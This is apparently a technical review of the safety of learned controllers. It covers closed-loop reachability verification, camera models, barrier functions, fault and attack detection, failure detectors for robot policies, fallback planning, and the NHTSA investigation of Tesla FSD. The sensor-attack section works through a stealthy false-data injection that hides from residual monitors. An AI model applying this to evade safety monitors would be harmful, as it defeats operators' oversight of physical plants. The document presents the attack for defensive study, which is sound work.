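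Researchers still lack a safety filter that works for plants with dozens of state variables, provably handles several constraints at once, and remains valid when it depends on the same learned perception as the policy.

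## Verifying the closed loop before operation

A safety filter protects the plant only if its safe set is invariant, and a policy without a filter needs its own safety proof. Testing covers only some of the possible starting states, so formal verification works with whole sets of states. Software computes a set that contains every state the loop could reach from any permitted start under any permitted disturbance. If this set contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe over the period the calculation covers.

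### Proofs about the network alone

Much of the early work left out the plant and asked what a network could output for a given range of inputs. It tried to prove properties of the form

$$x \in \mathcal X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \notin \mathcal Y$$

where $f$ is the network. For a collision-avoidance network, $\mathcal X$ might contain every encounter with another aircraft close ahead, and $\mathcal Y$ the advice "clear of conflict".

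*Reluplex* (2017) applied this approach to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. These networks combine weighted sums with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sums are easy to analyse, but each ReLU creates two cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) combinations of cases. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as a major obstacle.

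*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes the Reluplex solver as an extension of the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. The solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, corrects these inconsistencies as it proceeds, and splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017) calls the method sound and complete, meaning that its proofs are correct and that, given enough time, it can settle any property of this kind. Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

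A correct proof about a network can still leave the loop unsafe. Take a controller with two ReLUs:

$$u = -0.7\,\max(0, x) + 0.7\,\max(0, -x)$$

This equals $-0.7x$ for every $x$. A verifier can prove that for any $x$ between 0.5 and 1, the controller pushes back by at least 0.35. This bound still holds if the plant's growth factor is 1.8 instead of 1.2, but the deviation then grows by 10% at each step.

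A collision-avoidance example in Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, shows the same gap. Nine small networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or carry on, and the pilot accelerates in response. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above another one and must stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. With the same networks and an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the loop is provably safe when the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but unsafe when the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

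### Computing a reachable set

To include the plant, a verifier typically repeats these steps:

1. Start with the set of permitted starting states.
2. Bound the controller's output over the whole set.
3. Use the plant model to bound the next state, allowing for every permitted disturbance.
4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe states.
5. Continue from the new set until the required time has passed.

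Consider the one-variable loop with the two-ReLU controller, no disturbance, and starts between −1 and 1. The simplest method tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so $u$ lies between −0.7 and 0.7. The term $1.2x$ lies between −1.2 and 1.2. Adding the extremes gives

$$-1.9 \le x_{k+1} \le 1.9$$

In fact $x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k$, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The interval bound is wider because the calculation combines $x = 1$ in the plant with $u = +0.7$ from the controller, although the controller gives that output only at $x = -1$. This excess width is called over-approximation, and it compounds with each step. After ten steps the interval bound is about ±613, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

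The computed set always contains the true one, so over-approximation cannot make an unsafe loop look safe, though it can prevent us from proving that a safe loop is safe. For example, if the limit were 1.5, the bound of 1.9 would not establish whether the loop is safe.

Splitting the starting set at zero helps because each ReLU is then fully on or fully off in each half. With intervals alone, the bound falls only to ±1.2, since the method still treats $x$ and $u$ as unrelated. If the verifier also keeps the relation $u = -0.7x$, the positive half gives $1.2x - 0.7x = 0.5x$, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The negative half gives −0.5 to 0, and the two halves together give the exact range.

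The new set lies inside the starting set, so the loop can never leave the interval from −1 to 1. Computing one step is therefore enough to prove safety for all time. Without such an invariant set, the proof covers only the steps computed.

Verifiers can often avoid a split by enclosing a ReLU between two straight lines. For inputs from −1 to 1, its output is at most $(x+1)/2$, and both 0 and $x$ are valid lower limits. In this example, a lower limit with slope 1 for each ReLU gives the exact bound of ±0.5, while slope 0 gives ±1.2. Modern tools adjust these slopes automatically. In larger networks some error usually remains, and the verifier has to split again.

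The verifier's running time depends on what it splits. Splitting on $n$ undecided ReLUs produces up to $2^n$ cases. Smaller starting sets leave fewer ReLUs undecided, but halving the range of each state variable produces 4 sets for a plant with two variables and 4,096 for one with twelve. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a network is NP-complete even without a plant, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

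### Replacing the camera with a generative model

Verification requires a model of everything in the loop, which makes it harder when the system uses a camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established way to mathematically model the wide range of images a system might encounter.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce images like those in a data set. The controller steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 m/s. Its neural network takes an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance $p$ from the centreline and its heading error $\theta$. The steering angle is then $-0.74p - 0.44\theta$.

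The generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. Its inputs are $p$, $\theta$ and two latent variables that represent other changes in the image, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, small enough for existing verifiers to handle.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible values of $p$ and $\theta$ into 16,384 cells. They bounded the steering angle in each cell over all permitted latent values, then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The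 analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, probably because they had no room to turn.

These guarantees hold only for images the generator can produce. To check the generator's coverage, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. This check cannot reveal conditions missing from the training images, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work.

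A poor generator can make a proof easier. The team rejected one version that appeared to produce only images of the gaps between centreline dashes. A proof based on it would have omitted the dashes. They also narrowed the latent range from ±1 to ±0.8 after finding unrealistic images at the extremes in early results. Narrowing the range barely changed the coverage measure, but it meant the team partly chose which images the proof had to cover.

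### Later work on camera-based control

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced the over-approximation in the taxiing proof in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. The original method bounded the steering separately from the state and rounded each result up to whole cells. They analysed the network and plant together, which reduced the final set from 661 cells to 383. Analysing two control steps at a time, and rounding only after the second, reduced it to 240.

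Rounding caused more trouble in their second test, a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. Each cell covered 0.6 metres of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. At 0.3 m/s the car moves only 1.5 centimetres in one control step of 0.05 seconds, but it can still cross a cell boundary. The method then treats every position in the next cell as possible. After about a hundred such steps, a nearly stationary car 60 metres away appears able to hit the stopped vehicle in five seconds.

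Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe for a controller with convolutional layers when they analysed one step at a time. When they analysed three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 others, and the remaining 38.7% were inconclusive. Running the controller at 5 Hz instead of 20 Hz cut the inconclusive share to 3.5%, because the car moved further between roundings. Although this made the controller easier to verify, it also made braking slightly worse, with 4.4% more unsafe cells.

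*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a cell stays unknown. A mixed cell contains both safe and unsafe starts. In the one-variable loop with an actuator limit of 0.3, for example, a cell from 1.4 to 1.6 is mixed because the state can return only from starts below 1.5. A loose cell has only one kind of start, but the computed bounds are too wide to show which. Geng and colleagues split mixed cells near the estimated safety boundary, and loose cells along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. On a simulated pole balanced on a cart, this left 8.18% of the starting set unknown, compared with 21.88% when they halved cells along every dimension.

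Their camera model produces exactly one image for each state. This gives much tighter bounds than a GAN, but the proof then leaves out changes in lighting and other variation at a given state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) restores some of this variation with latent variables that represent physical quantities, so engineers know which range of conditions the proof covers.

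Akinwande and colleagues also first simulated runs from many starting states to find failures, then computed reachable sets for the remaining cells, splitting cells where necessary. For cells still unknown, they worked backwards from a collision to find which states could lead to it. This settled every cell of the braking problem with the earlier GAN, including the 38% left open before. With their own camera model, they settled over 80% of a colour version that nobody had verified. They also tested the new camera model on taxiing images, but did not repeat the taxiing proof.

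The guarantee still depends on how accurate the camera model is. Akinwande and colleagues trained theirs on simulated runs in which the controller received the true state, so the training data may include few of the states that the car reaches only because of perception errors.

Another approach does not use generated images. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) assumes a bound on the difference between the perceived and true states, then finds the states from which the worst errors within that bound could drive the taxiing aircraft off the runway. One controller corrected the aircraft's sideways position so strongly that a misperceived position sent it off the runway. Another corrected the heading so strongly that the aircraft could drift off course while appearing to be aligned. Engineers using this approach have to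 show that the error bound holds for real images, rather than that an image generator is accurate.

### The ARCH competition

The ARCH workshops on verifying continuous and hybrid systems hold an annual competition that tests how well current tools handle neural controllers in closed loops. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems. The plants had between 2 and 12 state variables, and the networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The controllers received state variables, not images.

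| Problem | State variables | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Simplified airplane | 12 | Three tools found a violation within seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set; CROWN-Reach could not decide |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No tool proved it for the full starting set |

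The number of state variables does not explain which problems remained unsolved. The docking spacecraft has linear dynamics and a fairly simple network, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of its position, which made the proof difficult. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA succeeded there only when each starting range was reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

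Training can make a controller easier to verify. For a simulated robot that had to avoid an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) described better verification results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools could solve nearly the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, though JuliaReach became faster. They call for harder problems, with larger networks and richer plant dynamics.

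### Verifying learned barrier functions

If a safety filter uses a trained network $h$ as its barrier, engineers have to prove that every state with $h(x) \ge 0$ meets the constraints. They also have to prove that, at every state where $h(x) = 0$, some available action keeps $h$ from decreasing under every permitted disturbance.

A ReLU network divides the state space into regions and is linear within each one. The verifier therefore needs to check only the regions that the boundary $h = 0$ passes through. It can start in one of these regions and move from neighbour to neighbour, but it must also find any separate pieces of the boundary. Where regions meet, the slope of $h$ changes abruptly, so those edges need their own check.

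For the braking vehicle with an adverse acceleration of up to 1 m/s², the exact barrier is $d - v^2/8$. Suppose training produces this approximation for speeds up to 20 m/s:

$$h = d - 1.25\,v - 2.5\,\max(0, v - 10)$$

The function $h$ matches the exact barrier at 0, 10 and 20 m/s and is stricter in between. The vehicle can stop in time from every state with $h \ge 0$, but $h$ is still not a valid barrier. At 20 m/s and 50 metres, $h$ is zero, and keeping it from falling would take 6.3 m/s² of braking, but the brakes deliver only 5 m/s². A filter using $h$ would have no permitted action there, even though full braking would stop the vehicle just in time.

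Making the function steeper fixes this:

$$h = d - 2.5\,v - 2.5\,\max(0, v - 10)$$

Under full braking, this $h$ never falls at any speed up to 20 m/s, but the vehicle now needs 75 metres at 20 m/s instead of 50. Dividing the speed range into ten equal pieces would reduce this to 55 metres but add regions to check. As with Lyapunov functions, engineers can search for violations and retrain on them before attempting the proof.

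### Assumptions behind the proofs

A verifier can account for model error if engineers state its range. If the growth factor in the one-variable loop lies between 1.1 and 1.3, any state within ±1 moves to within ±0.6 at the next step, so the ±1 interval is still invariant. Most proofs in the competition allow for much less model error. Only one of the 12 plant models, a simple car, includes a disturbance term, and it is at most 0.0001.

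In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) bound how far a loop with a neural controller can depart from a reference loop with a trusted controller. Their analysis includes fast unmodelled dynamics and time delays. It replaces the uncertain part of the plant with an inequality relating its inputs to its outputs, and a result that holds for every signal satisfying the inequality also holds for the plant. They applied the method to a robot arm and a simulated Apollo lander. Engineers still have to show that the real machine satisfies the inequality.

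Changing the timing of controller updates can reverse a verification result. For a pendulum in the ARCH competition, three tools modeled a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and all three proved the loop safe. A fourth, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found a violation with the same network and plant. A change in update rate therefore requires a new proof, even if the controller becomes faster. A verifier can account for a fixed delay by adding past measurements to the state, but a two-step delay turns a one-variable loop into a three-variable problem.

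Most of these proofs do not cover sensor failures. The competition's controllers receive exact states, and the taxiing generator was not trained on images of a blocked lens or another aircraft on the runway. Engineers leave these cases to run-time monitors, such as the one that Collins Aerospace and its partners tested on a Boeing taxiing system with a simulated defect in the learned component.

Researchers still lack a closed-loop proof for a full-size perception network that covers real rather than generated camera images and allows for realistic model error, variable timing and sensor failures.

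## Detecting faults and unfamiliar conditions, and recovering

A closed-loop proof applies only to the plant, sensors and surroundings it assumes. Any of these can change in service, and a monitor has to detect the change while there is still time to respond. A single detector isn't enough, because different problems show up in different data.

The brakes of the example vehicle may wear until they deliver only 4 m/s² of deceleration when the controller commands 5. An attacker may feed its radar false echoes. Fog may produce images unlike the network's training data even though the camera works. The policy may also perform badly when the hardware works and the images are familiar, for instance by braking too late for a cyclist.

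| Problem | What a detector can compare | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Broken part | The plant's response with the response a model predicts | Faults in parts that are not in use |
| Sensor attack | Sensors that an attacker would have to fool separately | False data that fit the plant model |
| Distribution shift | Current inputs with training or calibration data | Familiar-looking inputs on which the network is wrong |
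| Policy failing at its task | The current run with earlier runs | Failures that look like successes until the end |

### Residuals

Engineers usually detect faults with a residual, the difference between a measurement and the value a model predicts. In the one-variable loop, the residual is $x_{k+1} - 1.2\,x_k - u_k$, the disturbance calculated from the measurements, and it stays within ±0.1 when everything works. Suppose the actuator starts delivering only half of each command. The controller commands $-0.7x$ but the plant receives $-0.35x$, so the residual becomes $w + 0.35x$. The loop is still stable, but each step now leaves 85% of the deviation instead of 50%, so the state can reach 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67, instead of 0.2.

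Whether the monitor catches this fault depends on what the plant is doing. At $x = 0.2$, a push of +0.1 gives a residual of 0.17 and the monitor raises an alarm, but a push of −0.1 gives a residual of −0.03, which looks normal. Near zero the controller commands almost nothing, so losing half of that command makes no visible difference, just as weak brakes don't show when a vehicle isn't braking.

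An alarm is of limited use until the system identifies which part has failed. Engineers call this isolation, and they do it by computing several residuals that respond to different faults. Suppose the vehicle measures the gap with both a camera and a radar, and its speed with a wheel sensor. Software can compare the two gap measurements with each other and check whether each shrinks as fast as the speed implies.

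| Sensor that drifts or freezes | Camera gap against radar gap | Change in camera gap against speed | Change in radar gap against speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Large | Large | Small |
| Radar | Large | Small | Large |
| Speed | Small | Large | Large |

Each faulty sensor produces its own pattern of disagreement. With only the camera and the radar, a disagreement would show that one of them was wrong but not which. The patterns also depend on the model, which here assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If the obstacle is a lorry that pulls away, both comparisons with the speed sensor become large, as they would if the speed sensor were broken.

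### Sensor attacks

A broken sensor produces errors without regard to the monitor, but an attacker can choose errors that the monitor will accept. Let an attacker add $a_k$ to the measured state in the one-variable loop. The controller and the monitor both receive $y_k = x_k + a_k$, and the residual becomes

$$w_k + a_{k+1} - 1.2\,a_k$$

If the attacker makes the false part grow by exactly 20% a step, the last two terms cancel. A false part that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.38 after 20 steps and 2.4 after 30. The measured state follows $y_{k+1} = 0.5y_k + w_k$ and stays near the target, while the true state ends up more than 2 away from the target. Apart from the initial 0.01, the residual contains only the ordinary disturbance.

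This attack works because the plant is unstable, so the false signal can imitate a motion that would grow by itself. It also requires knowledge of the plant and access to the sensor. A simpler attack is to record normal measurements and replay them. The controller can detect a replay by adding a small secret variation to its commands and checking that the measurements respond. This check does not detect the growing offset, because the measurements still contain the genuine response.

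A sensor that the attacker cannot reach helps in both cases. Suppose an attacker adds one centimetre per sample to the gap measured by the vehicle's radar, at 20 samples a second. After 50 seconds, the radar's error is 10 metres. This drift is hard to distinguish from a speed error of 0.2 m/s when comparing radar with speed, but the camera and radar now disagree by 10 metres.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

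Real residuals contain noise, so any threshold low enough to catch small faults will also cause false alarms. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and independent from sample to sample, and the monitor checks 20 samples a second. A sample falls more than 3 standard deviations from zero with a probability of 0.0027, or once in 370 samples. The average time between false alarms is therefore

$$\frac{370}{20} \approx 19 \text{ seconds}$$

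Raising the limit to 5 standard deviations reduces false alarms to about one a day. Another option is to keep the limit at 3 but wait for three consecutive samples beyond it. The probability at each sample is then $0.0027^3$, which gives about one false alarm a month. Waiting for the two extra samples delays detection by 0.1 seconds.

The table also gives the average number of samples each rule needs to detect a fault that shifts the residual by 4 standard deviations. The third column shows what happens if the noise holds each value for a full second instead of being independent.

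| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms, independent noise | Time between false alarms, noise held for a second | Samples to detect the fault, independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample beyond 3 | 19 seconds | 6 minutes | 1.2 |
| One sample beyond 5 | 1 day | 20 days | 6.3 |
| Three in a row beyond 3 | 1 month | 6 minutes | 4.3 |

With independent noise, waiting for three samples in a row works better than the higher limit on both counts, at least for this fault. For a fault of 6 standard deviations, the higher limit is faster, because a single sample will usually cross it at once.

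Waiting for more samples before raising an alarm does not help when the noise is correlated. If glare or a gust pushes the residual beyond the limit for a whole second, the next 19 samples repeat the same error and add no new evidence. The rule expected to produce one false alarm a month then produces one every six minutes. A histogram of the residuals does not show this correlation.

Small, lasting faults call for a different rule. A shift of 2 standard deviations would take the three-in-a-row rule about 15 seconds to detect on average. A cumulative sum adds up the evidence instead. With $z_k$ as the residual in standard deviations, the monitor computes

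$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + z_k - 1)$$

and raises an alarm when $S$ exceeds 8. For positive shifts and independent noise, this also gives roughly one false alarm a month, yet it detects the same small fault in about nine samples, or just under half a second. It is even more sensitive to correlation. If the noise holds each value for a second, any value above 1.4 is enough to trigger an alarm, and that happens about every 12 seconds.

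Rare glitches make the calculated false-alarm rate wrong in a different way. A sensor that returns one wild value in 10,000 samples crosses the limit of 5 about every eight minutes, even if a bell curve predicts far fewer crossings. Requiring three crossings in a row before raising an alarm would filter out these isolated glitches. Designers should therefore count false alarms per hour of operation in long recordings from the real sensor, instead of calculating the rate from the distribution of a single sample.

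### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Plant models don't predict the next camera image, so a monitor for images needs another kind of score. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It learns from the training images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error indicates how unfamiliar an image is.

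DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme supported monitors that turn such scores into alarms using conformal prediction. The monitor ranks each new score among $n$ scores from familiar images:

$$p_k = \frac{1 + \text{number of familiar scores at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

If the monitor has scores from 99 familiar images, a new image that looks stranger than all of them gets $p = 0.01$. A familiar image gets a value that low about 1% of the time, or once every five seconds on average at 20 images a second. The monitor therefore has to combine evidence from several images. It can do this by starting with $M = 1$ and multiplying $M$ by $0.5/\sqrt{p_k}$ at each image. An image with $p = 0.01$ multiplies $M$ by 5, so three in a row at the start raise it to 125. If all the images are familiar and their $p$ values are independent, the chance that $M$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

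This guarantee is attractive because it covers the whole period of operation, but familiar images mostly shrink $M$. After a minute of them, it would take about eight seconds of the strangest possible images to raise an alarm. A practical monitor therefore restarts the calculation regularly or uses only recent images, which removes the limit on false alarms over the monitor's lifetime. Successive video images are also strongly correlated, which causes the same problem as correlated noise.

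An unfamiliar image can be harmless. A new billboard, for example, may score high for unfamiliarity without affecting the network's estimate of the gap. The network can also misjudge an image that looks ordinary.

### Detecting a policy that is failing

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained policy that sometimes failed to put a square part on a peg. It dropped the part early or late, didn't pick it up, or left it tilted on the peg. Because nobody can list every such failure in advance, the paper's detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs.

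Its most consistent version trains a network to convert observations from successful demonstrations into numbers that follow a bell curve. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce unusually large numbers. The detector adds up the squares of the numbers and compares this score with a threshold that changes during the task. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from recorded successes, so that a new successful run stays below it from start to finish with a chosen probability. This holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

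Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged as failures, so guessing gives 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages take the best score for each setting, whereas a developer has to choose one before knowing the results.

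A detector with 76% accuracy would raise many false alarms. For example, if the policy fails in 5% of its runs, a detector that catches 76% of failures and also flags 24% of successes would, in 1,000 runs, catch 38 of the 50 failures and interrupt 228 successes. Six out of seven alarms would then be false.

Detectors calibrated under ordinary conditions did worse in unfamiliar ones. When the robot started with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, they flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been justified. Calibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but it requires collecting those runs first.

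FAIL-Detect is fast enough for real-time use. Its main score took 0.04 seconds or less per step, while an earlier method that samples 256 possible actions and checks their consistency took 1.45 seconds. With the best score in each setting, alarms came on average before a successful run would have finished, which is early enough to save time on a failing attempt but not necessarily before the failure itself. In the examples Xu and colleagues illustrate, the alarm came as the part slipped from the gripper or a fold failed.

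*SAFE* (2025) addresses failure detection for robots that carry out many tasks using vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models succeed on about 80% to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% of new ones, which makes a failure detector more necessary. Because the robots constantly face new tasks, a detector that treats everything new as a failure would be useless.

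*SAFE* trains a small network to detect failures from the policy's internal activations, the numbers in its last layer before it produces an action. The training runs include successes and failures, each with a single label for the whole run. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step. *SAFE* tests it on tasks missing from the training data and measures how often a failed run scores higher than a successful one, where guessing gives 50%.

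| Test | *SAFE*, tasks used in training | *SAFE*, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, average of four benchmarks | 81% | 78% |
| Real robot arm | 87% | 64% |

The drop on the real arm is the most important result for using such a detector outside a laboratory. The tasks there were more varied, and the activations from successes and failures did not separate clearly. An adapted version of FAIL-Detect's main score did worse still, at 52% on the new tasks, barely better than guessing.

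The false-alarm limit did not hold on new tasks either. With the threshold calibrated on familiar tasks, the false-alarm rate on new ones exceeded the limit on three of the five benchmarks.

They also compared the timing of the alarms with when a person watching the video would have stepped in. In simulation, many alarms came earlier. For one policy, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after only the first time step. The robot had hardly done anything by then, so the detector was probably recognising a difficult starting position or task rather than a mistake in progress. Such a warning can still be useful, since the robot can ask for help before it begins. The human labels are also uncertain, because a robot that freezes may yet recover, and some runs looked fine until they ran out of time.

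### Recovering with the remaining parts

After an alarm, a robot arm at a table can usually stop and wait, but a vehicle or aircraft may have to keep controlling itself with whatever still works.

If a monitor finds that the actuator in the one-variable loop delivers half of each command, the controller can double its commands. Near zero, the loop then behaves as it did before the fault. The lost strength does not come back, however. With commands limited to 0.3, the plant receives at most 0.15. Under disturbances of up to 0.1, the largest deviation the controller can hold falls from 1 to

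$$5 \times (0.15 - 0.1) = 0.25$$

If the state has already reached 0.5 when the alarm comes, a steady push of 0.1 will carry it away even if the diagnosis is correct. A machine with spare actuators has more ways to recover. An aircraft can shift work from a jammed control surface to the others. A vehicle with one failed brake can brake harder on the other wheels and steer against the pull, as long as the tyres keep their grip.

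A wrong diagnosis can itself cause harm. Suppose the actuator is healthy and the measurement arrives one step late, but a false alarm makes the controller double its commands. The roots of the loop's characteristic equation grow in magnitude from 0.84 to 1.18, past the stability limit of 1, so the stable loop becomes unstable.

When a sensor fails, the estimator can drop it and continue with the rest. If the camera fails in front of a stationary obstacle, the vehicle can estimate the remaining gap by subtracting the distance it has travelled since the last good measurement. A speed error of 0.5 m/s makes that estimate wrong by 2 metres after four seconds, which is tolerable for finishing a stop. Continuing to drive this way would be reckless, because the vehicle would not detect a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera failed.

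The estimator may have accepted bad measurements for several samples before the alarm, so it also has to correct its current estimate. Keeping a short record of past measurements allows the software to go back to the last trustworthy estimate and recompute from there.

### Keeping a backup plan feasible

A backup plan works only if the machine is somewhere it can carry out the plan safely when it needs to. A delivery drone that loses its obstacle detector can land, but it must not land on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues deal with this by changing how the drone flies before anything goes wrong.

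Their method first defines a recovery set, a set of safe states that the machine can remain in without the learned perception. For the drone, it contains the states in which it has landed away from the road. At each step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan $u^F$ that lasts $T + 1$ steps and uses only the sensors that will survive the failure. The fallback plan must satisfy

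$$\mathcal R_k(\hat x, u^F) \subseteq \mathcal X \;\text{ for } k = 0, \dots, T, \qquad \mathcal R_{T+1}(\hat x, u^F) \subseteq \mathcal X_R$$

Here $\mathcal R_k$ contains every true state the machine could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, given the estimate $\hat x$, the permitted perception error and any permitted disturbance. $\mathcal X$ is the set of states that meet the constraints, and $\mathcal X_R$ is the recovery set.

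Both plans must begin with the same action, so if the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the machine has already taken the first step of the fallback plan and can continue with the rest. In a simulation, the drone approached the road, slowed down while it could still land on the near side, and crossed once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. When the drone instead looked for a fallback only after the failure, it came down on the road. These simulations assumed a perfect monitor.

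For an imperfect monitor, Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm on complete runs. From each run with a perception failure, they take a single number, the anomaly score at the first step where the error exceeds its permitted bound. If $\delta$ is the chosen risk and $m$ is the number of recorded runs with a failure, the chance of missing a new failure is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{m+1}$$

provided the new failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. A total risk of 10% requires at least ten recorded failures, and 1% requires at least a hundred. The formula contains an extra term for any difference between the distributions, but nobody can put a useful limit on that term without further assumptions.

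The test used a simulated aircraft that taxis using a camera. Its perception network was trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested in rain, snow and darkness. In a demonstration without the fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs. With the fallback, it braked to a stop when the monitor raised an alarm.

The team calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. The share of missed failures stayed within the calculated limit at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even at a permitted risk of 5%. At a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended off the runway. The remaining stops were unnecessary, because not every perception error leads to an accident. The method has no way to return to normal operation after a stop.

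Of these methods, this one handles recovery most completely, because one calculation covers the perception error, the alarm and the backup plan. Its guarantee holds only if the calibration runs contain the right kinds of failure and the alarm comes no later than the first step at which the error exceeds its bound.

### The cost of a late alarm

The braking vehicle can allow for a late alarm by keeping a larger gap. At 20 m/s it already needs a measured gap of 52 metres, including 2 metres for the camera's error. Suppose the camera network fails and the monitor needs 0.5 seconds to notice, during which the vehicle continues at constant speed. It travels another

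$$20 \times 0.5 = 10 \text{ metres}$$

so it must start braking while the measured gap is still 62 metres. At any speed, the condition becomes $\hat d \ge v^2/8 + 2 + 0.5v$. If the designer can spare only 52 metres, the vehicle has to slow to about 18.1 m/s.

Assuming constant speed is optimistic, because a policy that classifies the road as clear may accelerate. If it commands +1 m/s² and the slope adds another 1 m/s², the vehicle reaches 21 m/s before the alarm and needs about 67 metres to stop.

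Half a second allows ten samples at 20 a second. The cumulative sum takes about nine samples on average to detect a small fault, but some faults will take longer than ten. A designer who wants to rely on the 62 metres has to know how often that happens.

The delay is much longer if the backup is a person. Suppose the driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the alert and brake. Including the monitor's half-second delay, the vehicle travels 50 metres before it begins to slow, and the required gap grows from 52 to 102 metres.

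### Tesla's cameras in reduced visibility

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which relies on this kind of alert. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it and take over when it cannot handle a situation. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility in October 2024, after four reports of crashes in such conditions.

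NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the findings from that stage. In mid-2021 Tesla began to replace its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. NHTSA identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's responses, it found more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

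Without radar, FSD cannot check the camera's measurement of the gap against a second one. It has to judge from other signs whether the cameras can be trusted, and glare can affect its detection of vehicles and of the glare itself at the same time.

Tesla started work on an update to the degradation software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had received it. The agency also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting of crashes.

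On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and that this stage typically precedes a recall. The analysis will assess whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

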